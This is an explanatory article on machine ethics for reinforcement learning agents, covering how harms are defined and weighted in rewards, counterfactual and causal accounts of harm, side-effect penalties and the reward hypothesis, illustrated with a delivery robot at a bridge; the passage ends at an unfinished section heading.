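# Machine ethics for deep reinforcement learning agents: specifying harms, acting for reasons, and the comparison with human moral judgment

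## What a reinforcement learning agent is and where moral questions enter

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the expected total. Engineers have used RL to train robots, game-playing programs and controllers for electricity networks, and it is one stage in training many chatbots.

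Machine ethics is the study of how to make autonomous systems behave in ethically acceptable ways. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues, describes the field as bringing moral philosophy into an agent's decision-making. It overlaps with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025) ask what each discipline could gain from the other.

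Moral questions enter reinforcement learning mainly through the reward, the number an agent is trained to increase. Training makes behavior that raises the reward more likely and behavior that lowers it less likely, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid an injury that leaves the reward unchanged. Someone has to decide which injuries should lower the reward, by how much, and whether enough of something else can make up for them.

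### A delivery robot at a bridge

A delivery robot has to cross a narrow bridge on which a person is standing. It can squeeze past at once or wait until the bridge is clear. Completing the delivery earns 10 units of reward, and waiting subtracts 4 for lost time. If the robot crosses at once, there is a 5% chance that it will knock the person into the water, but the parcel arrives either way. A second person is in the river beyond the bridge, and the robot cannot tell from its sensors whether they are drowning or only swimming. The quickest way to reach them is also over the bridge.

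The scenario adapts one that Dargasz uses as the setting for an agent that represents moral reasons explicitly. The numbers are invented for illustration.

On these numbers alone, the robot does best by crossing at once, which scores 10, while waiting scores 10 − 4 = 6. Neither the possible fall nor the swimmer affects the sum, because nobody has given them a value.

### The decision process

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model with five parts. The states are the situations that can arise, described here by where the robot is, whether someone is on the bridge, and whether someone is in the water. The actions are what the agent can do in each state. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. For example, if the robot crosses at once, the person is still standing afterwards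 with probability 0.95 and is in the water with probability 0.05. The reward function assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.

The agent's task is to make the expected value of the discounted total as large as possible:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

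where r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps late counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The bridge example uses γ = 1, so that the 10 and the 4 can stand as they are.

A policy is a mapping from situations to actions, and it is what the agent learns. Many agents learn it by way of action values. The value Q(s, a) is the total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. If s′ is the state that follows and a′ is an action available there, the values satisfy

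Q(s, a) = the expected value of r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where "max" picks out the best action in the new state. An agent with the right values for every action needs no further foresight, since the best policy is to take whichever action has the highest value.

At the start of training the agent has only guesses. In Q-learning, a standard method, it moves the stored value part of the way towards what it has just observed, after every step:

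new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) point out in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* that nobody tells the agent which action was correct. It receives a reward for the action it took and has to try other actions to find out whether they would earn more.

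A program can keep these values in a table when there are few states and actions. Chaput and colleagues illustrate how fast the table grows with an agent that manages a household's electricity. If the agent can consume any whole number of watt-hours from 0 to 1,000, it has 1,001 possible actions. If it also chooses how much energy to buy, on the same scale, it has 1,001 × 1,001, or just over a million, which is too many to try out and compare. To reduce the number of entries, they group similar situations and similar actions with self-organising maps.

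Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes in a description of the state, such as a camera image, and outputs an estimated value for each action or, in other designs, the policy itself. Training adjusts the network's weights. Because all states share those weights, what the agent learns at one bridge carries over to bridges it has never encountered. This can lead to mistakes. For example, the network may give crossing much the same value whether the object on the planks is a crouching child or a suitcase. An engineer could look up the value for "person on bridge, cross at once" in a table, but a network has no such entry, so engineers have to test it to find out how it treats that case.

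### Model-free and model-based choice

An agent that chooses by comparing stored values, without predicting what each action would lead to, is model-free. A model-based agent has or learns the transition probabilities and the reward function, and uses them to predict the results of each action before it acts.

Suppose two robots, one of each kind, have trained at the bridge on the original numbers and both cross without waiting. The company then introduces an illustrative penalty of 100 whenever someone falls in. The model-based robot recalculates and finds that crossing is now worth 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, while waiting is still worth 6, so it waits from that day on.

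The model-free robot still has stored values of 10 for crossing and 6 for waiting, so it keeps crossing. Each time the person keeps their footing, the reward is 10 and the stored value doesn't change. On average, the first fall happens on the twentieth crossing. The reward is then 10 − 100 = −90, and with α = 0.1 the stored value for crossing becomes 10 + 0.1 × (−90 − 10) = 0. This is below the 6 for waiting, so the robot now waits, as its owners wanted, but only after causing a person to fall into the river. Its estimate is also wrong, because crossing is worth 5, not 0, and the robot can't correct the estimate while it no longer crosses.

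This is one reason engineers train in simulation, where a fall hurts nobody, but the simulated people have to fall about as often as real ones would. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) lists badly specified simulations among the persistent weaknesses of learned morality, along with its need for a large amount of experience. Prediction does not remove the difficulty either. If the model-based robot estimates a 1% chance of a fall, it values crossing at 10 − 1 = 9 and crosses.

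### Moral decisions outside the reward

Most discussion of ethics in RL concerns the reward function, but designers also make moral choices when they define other parts of the decision process, such as the set of states, sometimes without noticing. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the present state came about. People usually think that someone who has knocked a swimmer into a river has a stronger duty to pull them out than a passer-by. A robot can treat the two cases differently only if its state records who caused the fall.

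The list of actions available to the agent also matters. Chaput and colleagues cite a dilemma from a public collection, in which a smart home detects someone smoking marijuana and must choose whether to do nothing, alert the adults in the house, or alert the police. If the designer leaves out the second option before training begins, the agent can only learn to do nothing or alert the police.

Even the discount factor, γ, has moral consequences. Engineers often set it slightly below 1 to keep total reward finite and make learning more stable. At γ = 0.99, an injury a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same injury now. Few people, if any, would defend weighing injuries this way, but it is a side effect of a setting chosen for technical reasons.

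### From hand-written logic to learned behaviour

Machine ethics began with rules. The popular model is Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human. By 1981, Ferguson had proposed writing these laws in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Later researchers used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to state duties that a program could check its actions against, and some applied this approach to medical decisions. In 2011, Anderson and Anderson published a collection of essays that defined the field as "giving machines ethical principles", or a procedure for resolving the dilemmas they meet.

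Chaput and colleagues also use a classification by the philosopher James Moor. Ethical impact agents are machines whose use has moral consequences, which includes almost all machines. Implicit ethical agents have safe behaviour built in. Explicit ethical agents represent ethical considerations and use them, and full ethical agents would have something close to human moral understanding. Most researchers in the field aim to build explicit agents, since nobody knows whether full ethical agents are possible.

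Rules written in advance have the advantage that people can read them, regulators can enforce them, and in some systems engineers can prove mathematically that the agent will stay within them. Chaput and colleagues emphasize such proofs because a malfunctioning agent is one of the main things people fear.

One problem with giving a machine moral rules is defining the words in them. Tennant and colleagues use Asimov's first law to show that a general definition of "harm" for a robot is still lacking, since harm can mean such different things in different settings. Rules can also conflict. In one of Asimov's stories, a robot caught between two laws gets stuck and so endangers its human colleagues, and Winfield, Blum and Liu found similar deadlocks in experiments with "ethical" robots in 2014. Chaput and colleagues describe a drone that can stop only one of two missiles, one heading for a hospital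 and the other for the military building that houses the country's defences. The rules "protect lives" and "protect the defences" don't contradict each other, but the drone can't follow both in this situation. A designer can rank the rules in advance, but people disagree about the ranking. Fixed rules also don't adapt when what a society accepts changes. In a survey by Nallur, only one of ten approaches could adapt in this way.

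Learning could help with several of these problems. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz built GenEth, a system that derived a logical formula from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases, so that nobody had to write the rule by hand. RL removed the need for a formula as well. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman made the general case for it in *Reinforcement Learning as a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* in 2016. In 2018, Wu and Lin trained agents on the sum of two rewards, one for the task and one based on how far the agent's behaviour differed from the average in a set of human data. Chaput and colleagues doubt that such data always show ethical conduct, since people drive too fast and act out of spite.

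Tennant and colleagues place all this work on a spectrum, from explicit rules written by people to algorithms that infer preferences from human behaviour or text. Most mainstream methods sit near one of the two ends. Tennant and colleagues favour the less common middle approach, in which people state a moral principle and the agent learns how to act on it, for instance through a reward that encodes a particular ethical theory. A robot trained this way could learn for itself how to pass people on bridges, and its designers could still say which principle they had given it. Tennant and colleagues explicitly leave open which principles the designers should choose.

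### How researchers have built ethics into RL agents

A systematic review of research that combines RL with machine ethics found that the number of papers had grown since 2020 and peaked in 2023. Many of the papers change only the reward or the objective. Some add an ethical reward to the ordinary one, which gives the task several objectives. Others impose a constraint, so the agent gets no reward for good conduct but may be penalized for bad conduct. In some versions, the agent must respect the constraint during training too. Still others train several agents together and treat the benefit of the whole group as the ethical aim, often in problems of sharing resources fairly.

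The reviewers found that most papers do not train an agent to follow a named moral theory such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. Most also do not state whose standards the agent should meet. Those that do may name the developer, the user, a human expert or a person working alongside the machine. The reviewers also regard systematic testing as an open problem. This makes results from different teams' simulated worlds hard to compare, since a better result could come from a better method or an easier world.

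Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a recent trend towards building moral agents with RL while setting aside work in moral philosophy, and they try to bring some of that work back in. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object both to rule-based methods and to methods that reduce everything to a single reward. They argue instead for an approach based on virtues, the lasting character traits that some philosophers place at the centre of ethics. Both objections apply to the bridge example. A rule against endangering people requires the robot to wait, but also requires it to hurry if the swimmer is drowning. A single reward can always produce an answer, but that answer depends on numbers that someone had to supply.

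The first question about such an agent is how to specify the harms. This means deciding what counts as harm to the person on the bridge, how to measure it, and whether it may be weighed against the benefit of a delivery or a rescue. The second question is how the agent compares with people. A person at the bridge would probably wait too, and psychologists explain some human reluctance to harm with the same theory of learning that engineers use to build the robot, but how far the similarity goes remains an open question. The last question is whether a robot that waits does so for an ethical reason. The danger to the person is certainly a reason to wait, but it is much less clear that the robot waits for that reason, since training has only given it a higher number for waiting than for crossing.

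## Defining and measuring harm

Before putting a number on the fall at the bridge, a designer has to decide what the number measures, including whose harm counts. The person on the bridge and the swimmer count, but the designer may also want to protect a dog on the towpath, or the robot itself. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 simulated dilemmas in which a runaway trolley can hit humans, animals or robots. By default, the agent loses 100 points of reward if the trolley hits it and none if the trolley kills bystanders, because Rosen and colleagues score those deaths separately. An agent trained on that reward alone would have no incentive to protect anyone but itself.

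The designer also needs a unit of harm. Counting the people harmed is simple, but a bruise then counts as much as a death. Measuring how much each person loses avoids this, though if those losses are summed, enough bruises can equal a death.

Knoks and Slavkovik argue that the moral status of an RL agent's behaviour must depend on the moral status of some of its parts: states, actions, reward signals, learning algorithms or policies. In the bridge example, a designer could penalise a state (someone is in the water), an action (driving at a person) or a causal link (the robot's driving put someone in the water). If the designer penalises the state, the robot loses points whenever anyone goes for a swim, and it can gain by keeping people out of the river. A robot penalised for the action loses points for driving at someone who steps safely aside, but none for knocking a person in with a manoeuvre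 the designer didn't list. The causal link is closest to what people usually mean by harming someone, but it is the hardest to measure because it depends on what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Philosophers call the most widely accepted definition the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They compare the agent's action, a, with a default action, written ā, which the designer has to choose. If the agent takes action a in circumstances x and the outcome is y, the harm is

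h(a, x, y) = the expected value of max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

where U is the utility of the person affected and y\* is the outcome that the default action would have had for that same person. Nobody can observe y\*, so the formula averages over its possible values, given what did happen. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the person lost out. A matching formula for benefit keeps the cases in which they gained, and the expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between a and ā.

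Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%, who turn out to be allergic to it. The survival rates are equal, so an agent that maximises survival has no preference between the treatments.

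The treatments differ in expected harm if no treatment is the default and survival counts as 1 and death as 0. Nobody who dies after treatment 1 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0 and its expected benefit is 0.3. If the allergy is independent of how well a patient resists the disease, half of the allergic patients would have recovered without treatment 2, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and its expected benefit is 0.4. Both treatments improve survival by 0.3, but treatment 2 saves more people and kills some who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

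A designer can make an agent avoid harm by subtracting the harm, multiplied by a harm weight, from the agent's utility. Richens and colleagues tried this on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, measuring harm against a default dose of zero. Lowering the dose slightly from the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90% and the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

Penalising risk is a more familiar precaution than penalising harm, but it can lead to quite different choices. In another example, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. An agent that penalises variance never makes the trade. It multiplies the investment if the penalty is small and cancels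 it if the penalty is larger. The trade leaves Alice exposed to the same market swings, and a variance penalty counts those swings against the trade even though the assistant didn't cause them. An agent that penalises harm makes the trade once the harm weight is above about 12, and it never cancels the investment.

### Rewards that depend only on outcomes

A designer who tunes the rewards for one hospital could get the same result there more simply, by giving a lower reward for a death after treatment 2 than for a death after treatment 1. Richens and colleagues proved that no such reward works everywhere.

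They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome, as an ordinary RL reward does. They prove that, for any factual objective, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that an agent maximising the objective can choose a strictly harmful action, even if it retrains after the change.

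An example with two hypothetical hospitals shows why. In hospital A, the allergy to treatment 2 affects only patients who would have died anyway, so the treatment's harm is 0. In hospital B, it affects only patients who would have recovered, so the harm is 0.2. Both hospitals also offer treatment 3, which has the same 80% survival rate as treatment 2 and a harm of 0.1. Treatment 3 is therefore needlessly harmful in A, as treatment 2 is in B. A factual objective gives each treatment the same score in both hospitals, because the numbers of deaths and recoveries are the same. Whichever of the two treatments it favours will be needlessly harmful in one of the hospitals.

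The theorem requires the default action and at least two others whose possible results overlap, meaning the best outcome of each is better for the person than the worst outcome of any other. If the objective is the person's own utility, one alternative to the default is enough. The proof also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. Most importantly, the objective must stay the same while the world changes, and the theorem doesn't establish how often the damaging kind of change occurs. A well-chosen reward can therefore avoid needless harm in the setting it was designed for, but its designers can't count on that elsewhere. An objective that subtracts the harm itself is never strictly harmful, provided the agent recalculates the harm from a correct causal model of each new setting.

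### Estimating harm from data

That proviso is demanding because a trial can measure how many patients survive with treatment and how many survive without it, but no patient goes through both. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) stresses that trials therefore leave the joint distribution of the two outcomes unknown and give only upper and lower bounds on the harm. In the example of the two treatments, the survival rates of 50% and 80% are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2 for either treatment. The trial results alone would not show that treatment 1 is safer, and doctors would have to know how each drug works.

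Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, brought the comparison into RL and filled this gap with an assumption. They use records of past decisions to estimate the harm rate, the chance that an action gives a person a worse result than a reference action would have given. They subtract the harm rate, multiplied by a weight, from each recorded reward, then train an agent on the altered records with a version of Q-learning. The reference can also be a whole policy, such as doctors' current practice.

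To estimate the harm rate they have to assume how strongly a person's results under the two actions go together, expressed as a correlation ρ (rho). If the results follow a normal distribution,

harm rate = Φ[(r′ − r) / σ], with σ² = s² + s′² − 2ρss′

where r and s are the mean and standard deviation of the result under the chosen action, r′ and s′ are the same for the reference action, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. Suppose the chosen action has a mean of 5, the reference has a mean of 4, and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is 24% if ρ = 0, 16% if ρ = 0.5, and about 1% if ρ = 0.9. No amount of data of this kind can show which is right, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

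The method was tested on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. A policy trained only on the clinical outcome scored 6.06, with a harm rate of 0.27. With a harm weight of 5, the outcome fell by 13–16%, depending on ρ, and the harm rate fell by 58–70%. The harm rate reported for the policy trained only on the clinical outcome is the same for every ρ, although the formula depends on ρ, which suggests that the tests show how the assumption affects training better than how uncertain the harm itself is. The measure also compares results only within a single time step. If a drug damages the liver a year later, the damage lowers later outcomes but doesn't count towards the harm rate for the decision to prescribe the drug.

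Estimating the harm an AI system expects to cause is a separate problem from estimating harm to a person. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also defines this expected harm relative to a baseline decision, and shows that an observer can infer it approximately from the system's behaviour. This could help with deep RL agents, because an engineer cannot read expected harm directly from an agent's network.

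### Causes, second threats and defaults

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) think that comparing the outcome of an act with what would have happened without it sometimes gives the wrong answer about harm. In one of their examples, a military drone bombs a camp that turns out to be full of refugees. Rebels nearby were about to attack the camp and kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died even if the drone had done nothing, so by this comparison it did them no harm. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

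Beckers and colleagues define an action as harming someone if it meets two conditions. First, the person ends up below a default utility, a level of well-being that the designer sets for the situation. Second, taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, they change the action while allowing some actual facts to stay fixed. In the example, the rebels killed nobody because the refugees were already dead. If the bomb is removed but the rebels still kill nobody, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths and harmed them.

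Under the same test, an action can count as harm even if it prevented something worse. In one example, Bob's self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Bob would need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence, which injures him less badly than the collision would have. Under the definition, the car harmed Bob because steering into the fence caused him to be injured rather than unhurt. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a category of strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse. The manufacturer can then argue that the car harmed Bob but was right to do so. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him, and that he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. If the model includes alerting him as a third action, and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict.

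Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by choosing which effects of an action to include. If a thief robs Bob a moment before another thief would have, they calculate the direct harm, ignoring that the robbery deterred the second thief. They don't think direct harm is always the right measure. In one case, a thief takes $1 from Bob and so prevents a worse thief from taking $2. In another, Alice shoots a captive she can't rescue, to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, and Richens and colleagues think that Alice, in the relevant sense, did not harm the captive. They use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller adjust the method to get the desired answer.

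The causal definition also gives awkward results in some cases. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier is shot. He would have died either way, but the causal test allows us to assume that the first sniper still doesn't fire when the officer swims out, in which case the soldier survives. Under this definition, the officer therefore harmed him. The condition for strict harm doesn't change this result, because the alternative was equally bad, not worse.

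Both definitions use a default to separate harming from failing to help. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues get this result by setting the default utility at Robin's well-being without the clubs, and Richens and colleagues get it by making "keep the clubs" the default action. A waiter who gets no tip is a harder case, and Beckers and colleagues suggest that the customer harms him in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but not in European countries where he can't.

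Definitions of harm based on a default action and those based on a default utility also fail in different cases. An action can't be harmful compared with itself, so if the default is whatever the clinical guidelines recommend, a doctor who follows them does no harm even when the patient has a fatal allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison and that "no treatment" is the natural one here. With a default utility, nothing counts as harm if the victim ends up at the default level. Suppose a hacker steals money from Bob and a kind colleague gives him the same amount. Bob ends up where he started, so the theft counts as harmless unless the default is set above what he had. Richens and colleagues also point out that checking every alternative and every set of fixed facts is impractical when actions vary continuously, as drug doses do. Beckers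 and colleagues expect the models needed for questions of harm to be small enough for such checks to be practical.

### The baseline at the bridge

Suppose the person in the river is drowning, and the robot will save them if it crosses at once but not if it waits. Crossing still has a 5% chance of knocking the person on the bridge into the water. Waiting amounts to doing nothing. The table gives the harm of each choice under two defaults.

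| Robot's choice | Compared with waiting | Compared with crossing at once |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | No harm | One death, in the river |
| Crosses at once | 5% chance of a fall from the bridge | No harm |

If harm is measured against doing nothing, a robot that ignores the drowning person does no harm. If harm is measured against the best available act, and a life outweighs a 5% chance of knocking someone off the bridge, then the robot should cross, and ignoring the drowning person causes a death. But because crossing is now the baseline, a fall the robot causes while crossing no longer counts as harm. A designer who chose this baseline to make the robot take rescue seriously would also make it indifferent to the people it knocks over on the way.

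One way to avoid this is to compare each person's outcome with the best outcome that person could have had. Waiting then harms the drowning person, and crossing harms the person on the bridge whenever they fall. Richens and colleagues criticise a later, quantitative version of the causal account for making this comparison. Some patients who die after treatment 1 would have survived treatment 2, so treatment 1 counts as harmful although it never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment. In their model, the harm on this measure is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for treatment 1 and also 0.16 for treatment 2, so the measure misses the difference between the treatments that the counterfactual definition was meant to capture.

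People's expectations of an agent seem a better guide to the default than any general rule. Richens and colleagues compare a passer-by who doesn't treat a dying patient with a doctor who has a duty to give treatment 1 but gives nothing. The passer-by's default is no treatment, so the harm is zero, although failing to help may still be wrong. The doctor's default is treatment 1, so doing nothing has an expected harm of 0.3 in their model. On this approach, a delivery robot that waits while someone drowns does that person no harm, but a lifeguard robot with the same sensors and choices would harm them by waiting. People often judge omissions more leniently than actions, but this doesn't settle which duties a delivery robot should have.

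### Penalties for side effects

Some engineers try to avoid defining harm by penalising the agent for changing the world more than its task requires. They hope that most serious harms are large or irreversible changes. Two well-known penalties of this kind are relative reachability and attainable utility preservation.

Relative reachability penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach. For every possible state, the agent compares how easily it can reach that state now with how easily it could have reached it from a baseline state, and the penalty is the average loss. The penalty is high for breaking a vase, because the agent can no longer reach any state with the vase intact, but low for moving the vase, because the agent can move it back.

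Attainable utility preservation uses a set of auxiliary goals, which can even be random. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of action a in state s for goal i, the penalty is the average over the goals of

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

so the agent pays for any action that changes how well it could pursue those goals, whether it gains or loses ability.

Both penalties need a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects the penalty in the bridge case. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot done nothing, the drowning person dies in the baseline too. The robot has made nothing less reachable, so it incurs no penalty for ignoring them. If the baseline is the starting state, when the person was alive, their death counts. But so does every other irreversible change, including those that people make on purpose, so the robot could reduce its penalty by stopping someone from felling a tree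 on the bank.

A "doing nothing" baseline can be defined in two ways. Suppose the robot has just knocked someone into the water. If the baseline is doing nothing from now on, the person is in the water either way, so the robot can drive off without a penalty. If the baseline is having done nothing from the start, the person would still be on the bridge, so the penalty continues until the robot pulls them out. But if the penalty counts every difference from this second baseline, good or bad, a robot that has saved a drowning person can reduce it by letting them drown after all.

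These penalties also measure the agent's options and not anyone's well-being. A painful injury that heals completely may cost less than a broken vase.

### Harms that depend on the past

A reward can't give the robot a stronger duty to someone it has knocked into the water unless the state records who caused the fall. A broken promise raises the same problem. Suppose that on Monday the robot tells a woman it will wait whenever she is on the bridge. On Tuesday she is on the bridge, but the state is the same as it would have been without the promise, and crossing leads to the same next state. Any reward function then rewards crossing equally in both cases, so a penalty for breaking the promise would also apply if there had been no promise. A test of the robot's whole history could distinguish the two cases, and Rosen and colleagues score moral norms on complete sequences of states and actions.

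For training, the usual fix is to add a variable m to the state. It becomes 1 when the robot makes the promise and returns to 0 when the robot keeps the promise or the woman releases the robot from it. The reward function can then subtract 50 if the robot crosses in front of her while m = 1. The new value of m depends only on its old value and what has just happened, so the task is still a Markov decision process and ordinary learning methods work.

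Adding a yes-or-no fact about the past to the state doubles the number of states, so adding ten multiplies it by 1,024. Someone also has to anticipate which facts will matter. A designer could store the whole history instead, but the same history almost never occurs twice, so the agent would have to generalise from similar histories.

Recording who caused a danger is harder than recording a promise. A contact sensor can register that the robot touched someone, but it would miss a person who fell because they stepped back to let the robot pass. The robot needs a test for causation to set the variable correctly, and the drone and the two snipers show how much people disagree about that test.

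A longer memory doesn't help measure counterfactual harm, because when a patient dies after treatment 2, the record is the same whether or not they would have recovered untreated. The designer needs a causal model to estimate that. They can then calculate the expected harm of each action in each state and include it in an ordinary reward, as Li and colleagues do. These values hold only for the setting the model describes. If the hospital starts admitting patients who are more likely to recover without treatment, treatment 2 becomes more harmful, and someone has to recalculate the reward.

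## Adding harms into a single reward

The most common way to make an agent take account of harm is to subtract it from the reward:

reward = task reward − w × harm

The harm weight w is the number of points the agent loses for each unit of harm. If there are several kinds of harm, the designer multiplies each by its own weight and subtracts it. The reasoning behind this method, as Knoks and Slavkovik describe it, is that if moral good and evil are just more goals a user can specify, a designer can combine them with the other goals in one reward function and leave the rest to standard RL techniques.

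### The harm weight as a price

At the bridge, one person knocked into the water counts as one unit of harm. Crossing at once is then worth 10 − 0.05w, and waiting is still worth 6. The robot waits only if 10 − 0.05w is less than 6, that is, if w exceeds 80.

Each wait loses 4 points, so a weight of 80 makes one fall as bad as the time lost in 20 waits. The weight therefore sets a trade-off between falls and lost time, even if the designer never thought of it that way and simply raised the number until the robot looked careful in tests. Leaving harm out of the reward is the same as setting its weight to zero.

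With w = 100 the robot waits, because waiting is worth 6 and crossing is worth 5. If the company enters a busy season and raises the penalty for waiting from 4 points to 6, waiting is worth only 4, so the robot crosses, although nobody has changed the harm weight or decided that falls matter less.

The weight also depends on the unit of harm, since 100 per fall means something different from 100 per day in hospital. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) describes a similar problem for agents that add up scores from several moral theories. If one theory's unit is a million times smaller than another's, its scores are a million times larger and have far too much influence.

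A designer may try to avoid deciding how much a fall should count against other goals by making w infinite. Every action with any risk of a fall then scores minus infinity, so the robot treats a one-in-a-million risk the same as a one-in-two risk. A very large finite weight avoids this, but the robot will still accept a small enough risk of a fall. With w = 1,000, it waits when the chance of a fall is above 0.4% and crosses when it is lower.

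*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which is about training search agents, not harm, contains a similar calculation. The agent earns between 0 and 1 for its answer, plus a bonus of up to 0.25 for useful searching, so a perfect answer always scores higher than a worthless one. But an answer that earns 0.6 with the full bonus scores higher than one that earns 0.8 with no bonus, so the bonus can change which of two similarly good answers scores higher.

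### Harms that come later

Discounting reduces the penalty for delayed harms. At γ = 0.99, a harm that occurs after 100 steps carries about 0.366 of its full penalty. Suppose the robot can't knock anyone over, but crossing at once has a 5% chance of loosening a plank and causing someone to fall into the river 100 steps later. Crossing is now worth 10 − 0.05 × 0.366w, and the robot waits only if w exceeds about 219. With a weight of 100, it would refuse a 5% risk of an immediate fall but accept the same risk of a fall 100 steps later.

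How long 100 steps last depends on the control software. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds, and a future harm loses half its weight for every seven seconds of delay. If an engineer doubles the number of decisions per second and leaves γ unchanged, the harm loses half its weight for every three and a half seconds of delay.

One remedy is to set γ to 1, which works if every task ends within a limited time. Ecoffet and Lehman do this in their short simulated dilemmas. They also note that moral theories may disagree about how much to prioritize the present over the future, so each theory might need its own discount factor. Another remedy is to subtract the expected harm when the robot loosens the plank, without waiting for the fall. The harm is then not discounted, but someone has to be able to predict the fall.

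### The reward hypothesis

Many RL researchers assume that a single number can express any goal. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed this as the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

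They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are records of everything the agent observed and did. The preferences also cover gambles, such as a 95% chance of one history and a 5% chance of another. They prove that a reward can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
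- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this stays true when both are mixed in the same proportion with some third gamble.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: if the same event t comes before both A and B, the strength of the preference between them is multiplied by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

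The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. They guarantee that each whole history has a utility, and that the better of two gambles is the one with the higher expected utility. The fifth makes it possible to split that utility into rewards for single steps. If h is the history that follows event t,

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

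where u is the utility and r the reward. The discount can vary from one event to another, so this covers more goals than the usual fixed γ.

The promise at the bridge shows how a moral view can break the fifth axiom. Crossing is better than waiting if the robot has made no promise, but worse if it has promised to wait. Multiplying a preference by a number from 0 to 1 can weaken it but can't reverse it, so no reward expresses both judgments unless the state records the promise.

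A person who refuses to trade lives against minutes rejects continuity. Suppose A is a parcel that arrives a minute early, B is a parcel that arrives on time, and C is a death on the bridge, with nobody harmed in A or B. Continuity requires that, at some small enough risk of death, the person is indifferent between B and a gamble that results in C with that risk and A otherwise. If they would accept no risk of death to save a minute, no such gamble exists, and no harm weight represents their view.

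Defenders of continuity can reply that people accept such gambles all the time. Anyone who drives to a shop instead of walking puts others at a small risk to save time. A robot that put every reduction in the risk of death above its other aims would probably never leave the depot. Someone who refuses the gamble could answer that they only meant to rule out risks above some level. Such a limit is a constraint, and Bowling and colleagues show that a constraint on an expected total can violate both continuity and independence.

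Completeness is also open to doubt. Someone may believe that there is no fact about how many broken legs are as bad as a death. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals involving things that can't be compared or have no common measure.

Bowling and colleagues aim to state the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds, and they neither accept nor reject it. But Skalse and Abate titled a workshop version of their work *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. The mathematics in the two papers is compatible. The disagreement is about whether aims that break the axioms are common and reasonable enough to count against the hypothesis.

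### Aims that no single reward expresses

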